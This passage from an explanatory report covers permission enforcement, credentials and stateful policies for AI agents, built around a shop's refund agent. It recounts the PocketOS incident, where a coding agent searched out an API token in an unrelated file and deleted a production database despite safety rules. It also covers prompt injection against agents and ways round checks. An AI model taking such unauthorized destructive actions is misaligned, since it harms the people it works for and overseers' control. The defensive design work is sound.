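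The researchers collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and automatically generated manifests from their source code. They sent 96 of the manifests to the developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. The rest needed editing, so someone should check a generated manifest before it is relied on. Enforcement added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

Confinement also has to cover every program the agent can start. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes IronClaw, an agent that restricts which files and web addresses its tools can access, but only when it calls the tools directly rather than through an MCP server. Another agent, NemoClaw, runs entirely inside a sandbox, which leaves fewer gaps. For the refund agent, the shop could let the refund tool's process contact only the order database and the payment service. The process could still send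 a $250 payment request, because the operating system doesn't interpret the amount in the request.

### Where to run the check

Progent's check can run as a library inside the agent's own program or as a separate proxy. The proxy requires no changes to the agent, but it can't control built-in tools that don't use MCP. The library can also cover those tools, but it is easier to disable. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that a check inside the agent's program shares that program's memory and user account, so one line of code can switch it off.

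Where the permission check runs matters most for agents that can run their own code. If the refund agent's model can only request three tools, it has no obvious way to alter the harness. If it also has a command line on the same machine, it may be able to edit the file that contains the check. The shop can avoid this risk by running the enforcement point under a different account or on another machine, and by giving only the enforcement point the payment credential. Then, even if the model removed the check from the harness, the harness could not issue a refund by itself.

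### What a refusal should tell the agent

After the enforcement point refuses the $250, the agent still has to help the customer. If it receives only a bare error, it might mistake the refusal for a temporary fault and retry the same request several times. Progent's default message gives the reason for the refusal and adds, "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task." In its tests, this let agents complete the user's legitimate task after Progent had blocked a planted instruction.

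For the refund agent, a more specific message would help:

```
Refused: refund of $250 on order 5120.
Reason: the limit is $100 per order.
You can: refund up to $100, or pass the case to staff.
Do not repeat this request in the current session.
```

The agent can now offer $100 or hand over to a staff member. Suggesting permitted options is safer than telling the agent to try other tools, which could encourage it to look for one that lacks a check.

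More detail can also help an attacker. In Millstone and colleagues' system, the agent learns only that a call failed or is waiting for a decision, never which rule applied. The shop could reveal some rules and hide others. It could tell the agent about a $100 limit, since customers will soon discover it anyway. If staff are investigating an order for fraud, the system should tell the agent only that staff must handle the case, because the agent might repeat the real reason to the customer.

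A new session the next day won't contain this message, so the enforcement point must be able to refuse the same $250 again. It doesn't need a record of the previous refusal, because checking the same policy and ledger gives the same answer. The answer should change only if the policy or ledger changes, for example if the shop raises its limit.

If the answer to a refund request varied between sessions, a customer could keep opening new sessions until the agent paid. This is another reason not to let a model draft the refund limit for each task, since the software would enforce a wrong limit as strictly as a correct one.

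### What "0% by construction" assumes

Uppala says that the proxy's 0% rate of forbidden tool use holds "by construction", whichever model is connected. This claim is stronger than SEAgent's 0%, which is a result on particular attacks, but it holds only if several other conditions are met.

Mediation must be complete, meaning that no built-in tool or second connection to the payment provider can bypass the check. Zhou and Zhang add that one call can have several effects, each of which may need its own check. If the refund tool also emails a receipt, a check on the refund amount doesn't control who receives the email.

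The system's description of each tool must also be correct. If someone tagged the refund tool as "analytics", the proxy would give the analytics agent access to it. A description that was accurate when staff approved it can change later, so *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) requires the definition at each call to be identical to the approved one. The program behind the definition can still change or do more than the definition describes, as when the Git server leaked files without any change to its description.

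Attackers must not be able to alter the policy, the tool registry or the key that signs the agents' tokens. With a stolen signing key, an attacker could issue a token for any role, and the proxy would apply that role's permissions. Uppala's guarantee doesn't cover attacks on the key or the registry, or cases where an agent passes work to another agent with broader permissions.

Even when all these conditions hold, the agent can still do harm through calls that the policy permits. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on CaMeL, a system that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to let in his daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent called the right tools in the right order but granted access to the attacker.

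Permitted information can also reveal what the system hides. In four runs with Millstone and colleagues' boundary, the final answer contained a protected email address that had never entered the agent's context. The agents had worked it out from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another run, an agent searched a hidden field repeatedly and learned about its contents from the number of matches.

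The refund agent can likewise pay $60 for a lamp that was never broken, because the policy checks the order and the amount but not the lamp's condition. If the conditions above hold, the policy limits an attacker who fully controls the model's requests to $100 per order and $1,000 per day through the refund tool.

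## Whose authority does the agent use, and how are its credentials limited?

An enforcement point relies on the credential that comes with a request, so if that credential carries too much authority, it will approve requests it should refuse. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database this way on 24 April 2026.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounts how a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the company's production data. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it came across a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, and searched for an API token that would let it do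 so. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also permitted every other operation. One call deleted the production volume in nine seconds, apparently along with its backups. Explicit safety rules in the project's configuration did not prevent the deletion, and the "confession" that the model wrote afterwards is weak evidence of why.

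Thirty hours later, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the more recent data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company later recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps off-site backups for disaster recovery, and the ordinary backups still existed, although they looked unavailable in its dashboard.

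Customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through the dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect at once. A Railway employee explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave the API the same delay and applied it to backups as well.

| What went wrong at PocketOS | Limit that would have stopped it |
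|---|---|
| An agent on a staging task could read a file with a powerful token in it | A sandbox without that file, or a vault for the token |
| The token still worked long after its original use | A short expiry |
| A token for managing domains could delete storage | A token restricted to domain operations |
| The deletion took effect immediately | A delay, such as the 48 hours Railway added |
| The backups disappeared from view with the volume | A separate deletion step for backups |

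Crane and Railway disagree about the third row. Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to one workspace or project, but that the token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be right, because Railway's narrower tokens restrict where a token works, down to a single environment, and PocketOS's domains presumably belonged to its production system. A token for production could still have deleted the production volume unless it was also restricted by operation. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, a common standard for granting access, but designed them for outside applications that act for a user.

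The delay also doesn't cover every kind of deletion. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume.

The forgotten token is the most instructive part of the incident for an agent without memory, because every session can use a token in a readable file until someone removes or revokes it.

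### The confused deputy

At PocketOS, the agent used the token without being tricked into it. A program with broad authority can also be led to use it for someone who has less, a problem Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing file.

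The operating system checked the compiler's permission correctly. But the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and the request to write a file didn't indicate which one applied.

The refund agent has the same problem if its credential covers every order in the shop. A customer can type someone else's order number and ask where the parcel went, and the order database receives a valid request from the refund agent. The policy in the previous section prevents this by comparing the order's owner with the customer who logged in. A language model is an especially easy deputy to confuse because a customer can send it arguments and instructions as well as file names.

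Servers can also be confused deputies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists this problem first among the attacks it describes, with a proxy server as the deputy.

### The agent's authority, the user's, or the overlap

An agent can act with its own permissions, with all the permissions of the person it serves, or with only the permissions they share. Suppose the shop's staff also use the refund agent. The agent may refund up to $100, a trainee up to $50, and a manager up to $500.

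| Authority the agent uses | Limit when the trainee asks | Limit when the manager asks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | $100 | $100 |
| The user's | $50 | $500 |
| The overlap | $50 | $100 |

If the agent uses its own authority, it becomes a confused deputy for the trainee, who can get $100 refunds through it. If it uses the manager's authority, an instruction planted in a complaint could cost the shop $500. Limiting the agent to refunds that both it and its user are authorized to make avoids both problems, but the manager then has to make a $300 refund by hand, even though she is allowed to make it.

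When the user is a customer, limiting the agent to the permissions they share would prevent it from issuing any refunds, because customers have no permission to issue them. The shop has to define a permission that customers do hold, such as receiving a refund on their own orders through the agent. The customer's identity then determines which orders the session covers, and the agent's policy determines the refund amount.

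Whichever authority it uses, the agent should have its own identity. At Railway, the deletion looked like a call from any automated script. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues that every agent needs its own account, with minimal permissions and its own audit trail. An agent with its own account can still be a confused deputy, so the system still needs to check who is asking.

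Overlapping permissions are harder to handle when several people share one agent. In Silverlock's example, Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. If the agent summarises a document for Alice and then reuses the summary to answer Bob, it leaks the figures, even though each database query was authorised. Restricting the agent to what both may see would prevent the leak but make the agent less useful to Alice. The alternative is to label every piece of text in the context with the permissions that applied when the agent obtained it, and to check those labels before each answer. But a model mixes its sources when it writes, so it can't be relied on to keep the labels attached. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that solves this end to end. The refund agent avoids the problem by opening a separate session for each customer, as long as answers aren't cached across sessions.

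### The life of one credential

To issue the $60 refund for the cracked lamp, the agent needs a credential that the payment service will accept. The shop's identity service issues one when the session opens. It states, in Silverlock's formula, that "this is agent X, acting for principal H, to do task T". Here X is the refund agent, H is the customer and T is her complaint.

Each credential should be valid for only one recipient and one kind of operation. The shop could issue one token that only the payment service accepts, and only for refunds, and a separate token for reading orders. If the refund token leaks, whoever finds it can't use it to read the customer's address.

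The token should also expire soon. Ten minutes would probably be enough for the lamp. Expiry protects against tokens that would otherwise remain valid after their task is done, like the one in the file at PocketOS. It does little against an agent that misuses a token straight away, since the PocketOS deletion took less than ten seconds.

A proxy can add the credential outside the model's context, as in Anthropic's hosted service, after the enforcement point approves the call. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter arrangement called SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the custodian carries out only the operation that matches it.

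A thief might still copy the token from a log or from the proxy's memory, and an ordinary token works for anyone who has it. DPoP, an internet standard from 2023, ties a token to a secret key, which the sender has to use to produce a fresh proof for every request. Silverlock points out that this proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the contents. If faulty software changed the amount from $60 to $600 after the check, the proof would still be valid. The harness therefore has to finalize the complete request before checking it and then send exactly that request.

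Many systems also issue refresh tokens, longer-lived secrets that a program can exchange for new access tokens. An agent with a refresh token can extend its access indefinitely, even though each access token expires quickly. Under Silverlock's model, renewal can't restore a permission that the task has lost or extend the task beyond its maximum lifetime.

Suppose staff discover halfway through the session that someone has taken over the customer's account. They can revoke the credential, but this only works if the revocation reaches the payment service. Many services check a token's signature and expiry date themselves, without contacting the issuer, and would accept a revoked token until it expires. The shop can make the payment service check with the issuer each time, which adds a delay, or give tokens such a short lifetime that it hardly matters if a revoked one still works. Revocation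 also doesn't undo what has already happened. As Zhou and Zhang note, a cached result can outlast the permission to read its source, and a helper agent can keep working after the main agent has changed its plan.

### Exchanging one token for another

The customer logs in to the website, but the payment service is a separate system that needs its own proof of who requested the refund. Forwarding her login token is risky. An Amazon Web Services guide, *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, warns that this turns every tool that receives the token into a confused deputy. If the agent sent the token to a parcel-tracking tool, for example, the tool's operator could use it to read her order history.

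OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, known by its number RFC 8693, provides an alternative. The agent's software sends the customer's token to an authorization server and specifies which service it wants to reach and what it wants to do there. The server checks the token and applies its own policy. If it agrees, it issues a new token, which might contain these fields:

```
subject:   customer 88213
actor:     refund agent
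audience:  payment service
scope:     refund
expires:   14:10
```

The subject is the person the program is acting for, and the actor is the program making the request. The audience is the only service that should accept the token. A payment service that receives this token can tell that the refund agent is acting for customer 88213. If the agent forwarded her login token instead, the request would look as if she had made it herself.

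If the refund agent passes work to a delivery-checking agent, another token exchange can record the new agent as the actor and keep the refund agent in the same field as an earlier actor. This chain helps people trace what happened, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the second agent has less authority than the first, because the authorization server's policy determines what each new token permits.

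### Tokens that anyone can narrow

A macaroon, introduced by Google researchers in 2014, is a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting a server. It relies on a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

Suppose the payment service has a secret key K and issues refund token 731. The service that opens sessions then restricts it to order 6031, the cracked lamp, and the harness restricts it again to $60 before giving it to a helper program. With H as the keyed hash, the codes are:

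```
s0 = H(K,  "refund token 731")
s1 = H(s0, "order = 6031")
s2 = H(s1, "amount <= 60")
```

Each code is the key for the next one. The helper receives the three pieces of text and only the last code, s2. When the helper requests a refund, the payment service starts from K, recomputes all three codes and compares the last one with the helper's s2. If they match, the service checks the request against both restrictions.

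| What the helper tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund $60 on order 6031 | Accepted |
| Refund $80 on order 6031 | Refused, because the amount is above $60 |
| Refund $60 on order 4417 | Refused, because the token is for another order |
| Delete "amount <= 60" and refund $80 | Refused, because the codes don't match |
| Add "amount <= 600" and refund $80 | Refused, because the $60 restriction still applies |

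To delete the last restriction without detection, the helper would need s1, which it can't calculate from s2. It can always add text, but doing so never gives it more access, because every restriction has to hold.

The guarantee covers only the token that the helper received. The harness still has s1 and can refund more than $60 with it, so it must not let the helper see s1. The helper can also present its token twice and get $120 unless the payment service checks its ledger. The mathematics keeps a restriction in place but doesn't establish that it was the right one. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that combines macaroons with permissions chosen by their semantic match to the task. If a model chooses permissions that are too broad, every later holder inherits them.

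### Carrying the user's identity to the data

In AWS's worked example *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, published in August 2026, sales and finance staff use the same agent to ask about customers, but sales staff may see only contracts and finance staff only invoices. AWS rejects giving the agent access to everything and having its code filter the results, because one bug or planted instruction could then expose all the data.

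In the AWS design, a sales employee logs in and receives signed tokens that contain her department. The platform checks one of them before any of the agent's code runs. When the agent needs the customer database, its program sends another token to AWS's token service, which returns temporary credentials marked "sales" that can last 900 seconds. The database compares this mark with each record's department, so it refuses requests for finance records. The agent's own account has no access to the database, so a manipulated agent can't fall back on broader permissions. It also can't change the mark, which comes from the signed token.

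AWS's permission system can't control Salesforce, which is an outside service, so the platform performs a token exchange. Salesforce matches the resulting token to the employee's account and returns only the records she is allowed to see. The platform keeps the long-lived secrets used for the exchange, but the agent's program receives the token.

Access control is weaker for the third source, a searchable collection of documents. The agent's own code adds a department filter to each search, and AWS acknowledges that its permission system can't check this filter. For stricter separation, AWS recommends a separate collection for each department. The article's claim that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries" therefore applies to the database and Salesforce but not fully to the documents.

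AWS presents a design but doesn't report testing it against attacks. The design assumes that the agent's program always sends the right user's token. If one program served a sales employee and a finance employee at the same time and sent the wrong employee's token, the database would accept it as genuine.

With the same approach, the refund agent's order database would return only the logged-in customer's orders, even if the model generated a query for someone else's. A separate check would still have to enforce the $100 limit.

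### Passing work to other agents

When one agent delegates a task to another, it should pass on no more authority than it has. If the refund agent has a delivery agent check whether the lamp arrived broken, the delivery agent needs to read only one shipment record. It doesn't need the payment token, and it shouldn't receive the customer's complaint if a shipment number is enough.

Revoking access gets complicated when two agents give work to the same helper. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records who authorised whom as a network. If the refund agent's permission to use the delivery agent ends, the delivery agent keeps its access only as long as another valid chain of authorisation leads to it. A spending limit that several agents share needs a common record as well as narrower tokens.

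These delegation chains often cross company boundaries. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP deployment can involve a user, a host program, several clients and several servers, possibly run by different organisations. Silverlock judges that existing standards handle one step of delegation better than a long chain.

### Standards and drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs. Proposals first circulate as drafts, which can change or expire. Most of the methods above come from finished standards that predate AI agents, while the documents written for agents are less settled.

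| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Swapping one token for another | IETF standard, January 2020 |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Tying a token to its holder's key | IETF standard, September 2023 |
| OAuth 2.1 | General rules for granting access | IETF draft |
| AAuth, version 09 | Identity and permissions for agents | Draft submitted to the IETF, July 2026 |
| MCP authorization | Access to remote tool servers | Published industry specification, July 2026 |
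| Agent identity concept paper | Possible work by the US standards agency | Government draft, February 2026 |

AAuth, a draft submitted to the IETF, would give each running agent its own identity. It also includes tool permissions and an audit trail. Dick Hardt wrote the draft and submitted it under his own name. Anyone can submit such a draft, so its existence doesn't mean that the IETF has endorsed it.

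Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) is the closest thing to a common set of rules for agents' tools. Under it, a client must name the server it wants a token for. A server must reject tokens issued for anyone else and must not pass the tokens it receives on to other services. The July revision made it harder for one authorization server to impersonate another. According to Model Context Protocol's release post, clients must now check which server sent an authorization response, and they can't reuse one server's client credentials with another.

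However, the specification has important gaps. Authorization is optional, and the specification builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. Tool servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate through standard input and output should not use the specification, and should instead take their credentials from their environment, such as the computer's settings. This setup is common for coding agents, and it can leave secrets where an agent with a command line can find them, much as happened at PocketOS.

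Under MCP, a client's permissions can also accumulate during a long task. If a token is too narrow, the server can reply with a list of the permissions required. A client acting for a user should then normally request a new token that combines these with the old ones, so that the user doesn't lose access to earlier functions. Silverlock's model allows such requests only up to the ceiling set when the task started. The refund agent's identity service should likewise refuse any token that exceeds that ceiling, however often new sessions request one.

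MCP's scopes are also coarse. A server could define a scope called "refund", but the specification provides no general way to express a limit such as "up to $100 on this customer's orders". The tool server or the harness has to enforce that limit itself.

*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that an extension for managing MCP access centrally was stable. It lets an organisation use its existing login system to decide which tool servers its staff can use. Employees no longer have to approve each connection separately, but one overly broad central setting affects many people.

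Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. An independent project by Brennenstuhl, *Agent authorization, on the record*, is checking 39 public servers against 23 requirements of the July version. By early November it had results for 611 of the 897 server-requirement combinations. Brennenstuhl describes the data as partial, so it is too early to estimate how many servers comply.

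The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which sets no requirements for agents. NIST accepted comments until 2 April on the standards that organisations already use for agents, how to authorise and audit agents, and how to limit prompt injection (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* describes the result as a "potential" project whose scope and feasibility are still open.

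## How are rules about past actions enforced on an agent that remembers none?

Some of the shop's rules depend on past actions, such as how much its other sessions have paid out in refunds today. The refund agent can't supply this history because it starts every session with an empty record. A token can't supply it either, though it can prove that the agent may issue refunds on one customer's orders. The enforcement point therefore has to keep the history itself or look it up, and how much it needs depends on the rule.

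| Rule | History the check needs |
|---|---|
| No single refund above $100 | None |
| Refund only an order that the agent has looked up | This session's calls |
| No more than $100 in total on one order | Every session that has refunded that order |
| No more than $1,000 a day | Every session that day |

Software can check a cap on a single refund from the request alone. But the shop's limit applies to the whole order, so the software must also count earlier refunds.

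The look-up rule should reset with each session. On Tuesday the agent doesn't remember the order it read on Monday, so it should read the order again before paying. The two money limits have to carry over from one session to the next.

Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives a similar example. If software limits each order to one refund of no more than the purchase price, the shop can work out the most it could lose, whatever a planted instruction leads the model to request. But the one-refund limit applies across all sessions, so the calculation holds only if the record of past refunds survives.

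### A monitor with states

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider described, in general terms, programs that enforce such rules and called them security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a set of transitions. For each action the rule allows in a given state, a transition specifies the next state.

When a program requests an action, the monitor checks whether the automaton has a matching transition from its current state. If it does, the action goes ahead and the automaton moves to the next state. If not, the monitor blocks the action. Schneider's monitor then stopped the whole program, but an enforcement point for agents usually refuses the call and lets the session continue.

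For order 6031, the cracked lamp, "look up, then refund" needs two states and three transitions:

```
start in NOT READ

NOT READ  -- read order 6031 -->    READ
READ      -- read order 6031 -->    READ
READ      -- refund order 6031 -->  READ
```

The NOT READ state has no arrow for a refund, so if the customer types her order number and the model requests a $60 refund straight away, the monitor refuses. After the model has read the order, the same request passes this rule, and the checks on the amount follow.

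The automaton should move to READ only when the order database returns the order. If it moved as soon as the model requested the look-up, a failed look-up would still allow the refund. Under this rule, the system refuses a refund request sent together with the look-up, so the model must send it again once the order has arrived.

With three orders, the automaton needs eight states, one for each combination of read and unread orders. A program would just keep a list of the orders read. The daily limit works the same way, with the amount paid so far as the state. Counting in cents from $0 to $1,000 gives 100,001 states, which a program stores as one number. The look-up automaton resets every session, while the daily-limit automaton resets only once a day.

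A monitor of this kind can enforce rules that an agent breaks by taking a particular action, because it can refuse that action. These rules are safety properties, which means that a breach happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. "Every customer with a valid complaint eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property. However long the agent has done nothing, it might still pay later, so refusing an action would never help. A 24-hour deadline would create a definite moment of failure, but the monitor would still have nothing to refuse, because the agent would break the rule by failing to act.

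Refusing calls therefore can't make an agent finish its task. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, study enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them. The shop could build a simple one, a timer that passes any complaint still open after 24 hours to a member of staff. The customer would get an answer, but the agent still wouldn't have finished its task.

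### A new policy for every task

The shop can write its automaton once because its agent does one job. A general assistant gets a different task each time, and the right rule changes with it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine, developed largely at Google, for which a language model writes a new policy for each task.

One of their examples is also a refund. A user asks an assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A plain list of allowed tools would have to include the payment tool, and an attacker who took over the agent could then send any amount to anyone. A fixed recipient and amount would prevent this, but both are in the transaction history, which nobody has read when the task starts. Sapien's policies can refer to results that don't exist yet. In simplified form, this one would be:

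```
list_transactions, saved as "past"
then send_money, if the recipient and the amount
     match a payment received in "past"
```

The model that writes the policy reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It doesn't read any email or web page before the task starts, so an instruction planted in one can't reach it. It drafts the policy and checks the draft against a list of common mistakes. Ordinary software then compiles the policy into an automaton and checks every tool call the agent makes.

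Policies can put calls in a fixed order, offer a choice between calls, allow repetition, or let the steps of separate jobs interleave in any order. If the user tells the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list at a certain web address, the initial policy permits only fetching that page. The policy-writing model then uses the page's contents to write the rest of the policy. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore change what the agent may do, which Tiffany and colleagues accept because the user chose to rely on the list.

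Ordinary code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, a policy can use a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question. If an attacker tricks the model into answering yes, the policy's other conditions still apply.

Tracking the agent's progress is harder than in the lamp example, because one call can fit a policy in more than one way. Suppose the user wants Acme's invoice forwarded and Bob's question answered. Both jobs begin with searching the inbox, and the policy allows any search words. After one search, the software can't determine which job it was for, so it keeps both possibilities. Each consists of a state and the results saved in reaching it.

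| The agent's call | Possibilities that remain |
|---|---|
| Search 1, for "Bob" | Search 1 was for the invoice, or search 1 was for Bob's question |
| Search 2, for "Acme" | Search 1 was for the invoice and search 2 for Bob, or the reverse |
| Forward message 9 | Search 2 was for the invoice and search 1 for Bob |
| Reply to message 7 | The same |

The third call resolves the ambiguity because message 9 is an Acme invoice found by the second search. The software allows a call if it fits at least one remaining possibility, and then drops the possibilities it doesn't fit.

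### How well Sapien works

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash). They used the 97 short tasks in AgentDojo and the 108 longer ones in Toolathlon, a benchmark whose agents work with real applications such as GitHub and Notion. They compared Sapien with two baselines, no policy and a generated list of allowed tools.

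On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, run only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. All four models also tried a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, succeeding in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The security test assumed that an attacker controlled every call the agent made, and checked whether any sequence of calls the policy permitted would achieve the attacker's goal. It didn't measure how often models followed planted instructions.

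| Attacks that the policy ruled out | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, range over four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with Progent's 1.0% attack success rate on the same benchmark, because that figure came from running agents that sometimes resisted the attack by themselves, and Sapien's test doesn't count such resistance.

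More than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text, such as what the agent wrote in a file or message it was supposed to produce. On AgentDojo, 36% of the remaining attacks asked the agent only to output a certain sentence. This involves no tool call, so no check on tool calls could stop them. Toolathlon was harder because the researchers wrote its attacks themselves and aimed them at tools that the tasks needed. One attack was meant to change a job candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation in a file that the agent had to write anyway.

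The main practical drawback is the added time. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 seconds without a policy. On AgentDojo, the average ranged from 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and from 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. Most of the added time is spent writing the policy. The ordinary checks took less than a millisecond per step.

A policy can also be wrong. One required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury", so the policy blocked legitimate work. On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry, helped by a refusal message that included the condition it had failed. On AgentDojo, refusals were rare but more damaging, and the agent failed 11 of the 20 tasks in which a refusal occurred.

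Like Progent, Sapien treats the user's request as trusted, so the shop would have to write the task description itself and keep the customer's message out of it. Each Sapien policy also covers only one task. The policy for the day's thirtieth complaint starts with no record of the previous 29, so a daily limit needs records kept outside the policy.

### Two sessions and the last $60

The payment ledger is the obvious place for the daily total. The policy shown earlier adds the new amount to the ledger's total for the day and compares the result with $1,000. This works as long as refunds come one after another. Suppose the shop has paid $940 today and two customers in separate sessions each ask for $40. If both checks run before either refund is recorded, both can pass and bring the total to $1,020.

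| Step | Session A | Session B | Paid today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check reads $940 | | $940 |
| 2 | | The check reads $940 | $940 |
| 3 | $940 + $40 = $980, allowed | | $940 |
| 4 | | $940 + $40 = $980, allowed | $940 |
| 5 | The service pays $40 | | $980 |
| 6 | | The service pays $40 | $1,020 |

Both checks did the sum correctly, but the second used a total that was about to change. With twenty such sessions at once, the shop could pay $1,740. This can happen without any agent misbehaving, and better instructions wouldn't prevent it.

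Zhou and Zhang describe the same fault with two purchasing agents that share permission to buy one item. The remedy is to reserve part of the limit before paying, and to make the check and the reservation a single indivisible step:

```
reserve(amount):
    in one step that nothing can interrupt:
        if paid + reserved + amount <= 1000
            reserved = reserved + amount
            answer yes
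        else
            answer no
```

Programmers call such a step atomic, and ordinary databases support it. When session A requests $40, the records show $940 paid and nothing reserved, so the system reserves the $40. When session B then requests another $40, the records show $940 paid and $40 reserved. The system refuses because the total would reach $1,020, which is over the limit. The agent in session B can offer $20 or pass the case to staff.

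When the payment goes through, the ledger moves the $40 from reserved to paid. If the payment service rejects it, the ledger releases the $40. By then session B may have turned its customer away for lack of money, even though the $40 was never spent. The shop could instead split the remaining $60 into two allowances of $30, which would also keep the total within the limit, but then neither customer could get $40.

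The $100 limit per order needs the same treatment, since a customer can complain about the same order in two browser tabs. The ledger should reserve the amount against both the order limit and the daily limit in one step. If it made two separate reservations and the second failed, the first would continue to hold money that would not be paid out.

### When the payment service doesn't answer

Session A has reserved $40 and sent the payment request, but no reply arrives, so the shop doesn't know whether the customer has her money. With an idempotency key, the harness can repeat the request without paying twice, but it must still resolve the $40 reservation.

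The reservation has to stay in place until the shop knows the outcome. If it expired after ten minutes, another session could spend the same $40 even though the first customer already had it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a service may detect a duplicate request and ignore it without reporting whether the original succeeded. In that case, the harness has to query the service about the original request. Withdrawing the agent's permission stops a retry but not a payment already under way.

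After a timeout, a conventional program repeats the same request with the same key, but a language model may make a new plan. It might split the $40 into two refunds of $20, or offer store credit through another tool. The harness treats these as new operations and gives each a new key, so the payment service doesn't detect a duplicate. If the first refund did go through, the customer could end up with $80, which is still below the limit of $100 per order. The daily limit wouldn't stop it either if few refunds had been issued that day.

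The key should therefore be tied to the complaint rather than the individual call. The harness can build it from the order number and the damaged item in the shop's records, without using anything the model wrote. It would also work to have the enforcement point refuse every other refund or credit on an order while the outcome of any refund on that order is unknown, though this rule is blunter. In the automaton, this is a state called OUTCOME UNKNOWN with no arrow for a payment. The rule still applies if the customer opens a new session the next day, because the ledger holds the state. A customer with two broken items on one order would have to wait for the second refund until the first payment was settled.

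### Amazon's temporal policies

AWS sells a service that keeps part of this history. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (AWS, 2026) announced "temporal policies" and a separate way to limit the rate of requests. Both operate in a gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through. Teams write temporal policies in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar, AWS's earlier policy language. Cedar bases each decision on the current request, and Dogwood can also use the record of earlier calls.

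With the long names shortened, the shop's look-up rule would be:

```
permit refund
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h read_order::response{
        output.order: context.input.order
    }
}
```

The gateway permits the refund if a look-up succeeded within the past hour and returned the same order number. The shop also has to permit the look-up, because Dogwood denies requests by default and a refused look-up produces no response to match.

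AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the idea to a fictional private bank. Each trade above $25,000 needs its own approval from an adviser. An agent that has had no contact with its adviser for 15 minutes can still read prices but can't trade. Another rule is meant to limit each session's trades to $60,000 in total, but the published code adds up amounts from price look-ups instead of trades.

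The problem with the two $40 refunds can also occur in Dogwood. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a cap of $5,000. A policy that adds up responses allows all three, because no transfer has finished and there are no responses to count. Changing one word makes the policy add up requests instead, and it then refuses the third transfer.

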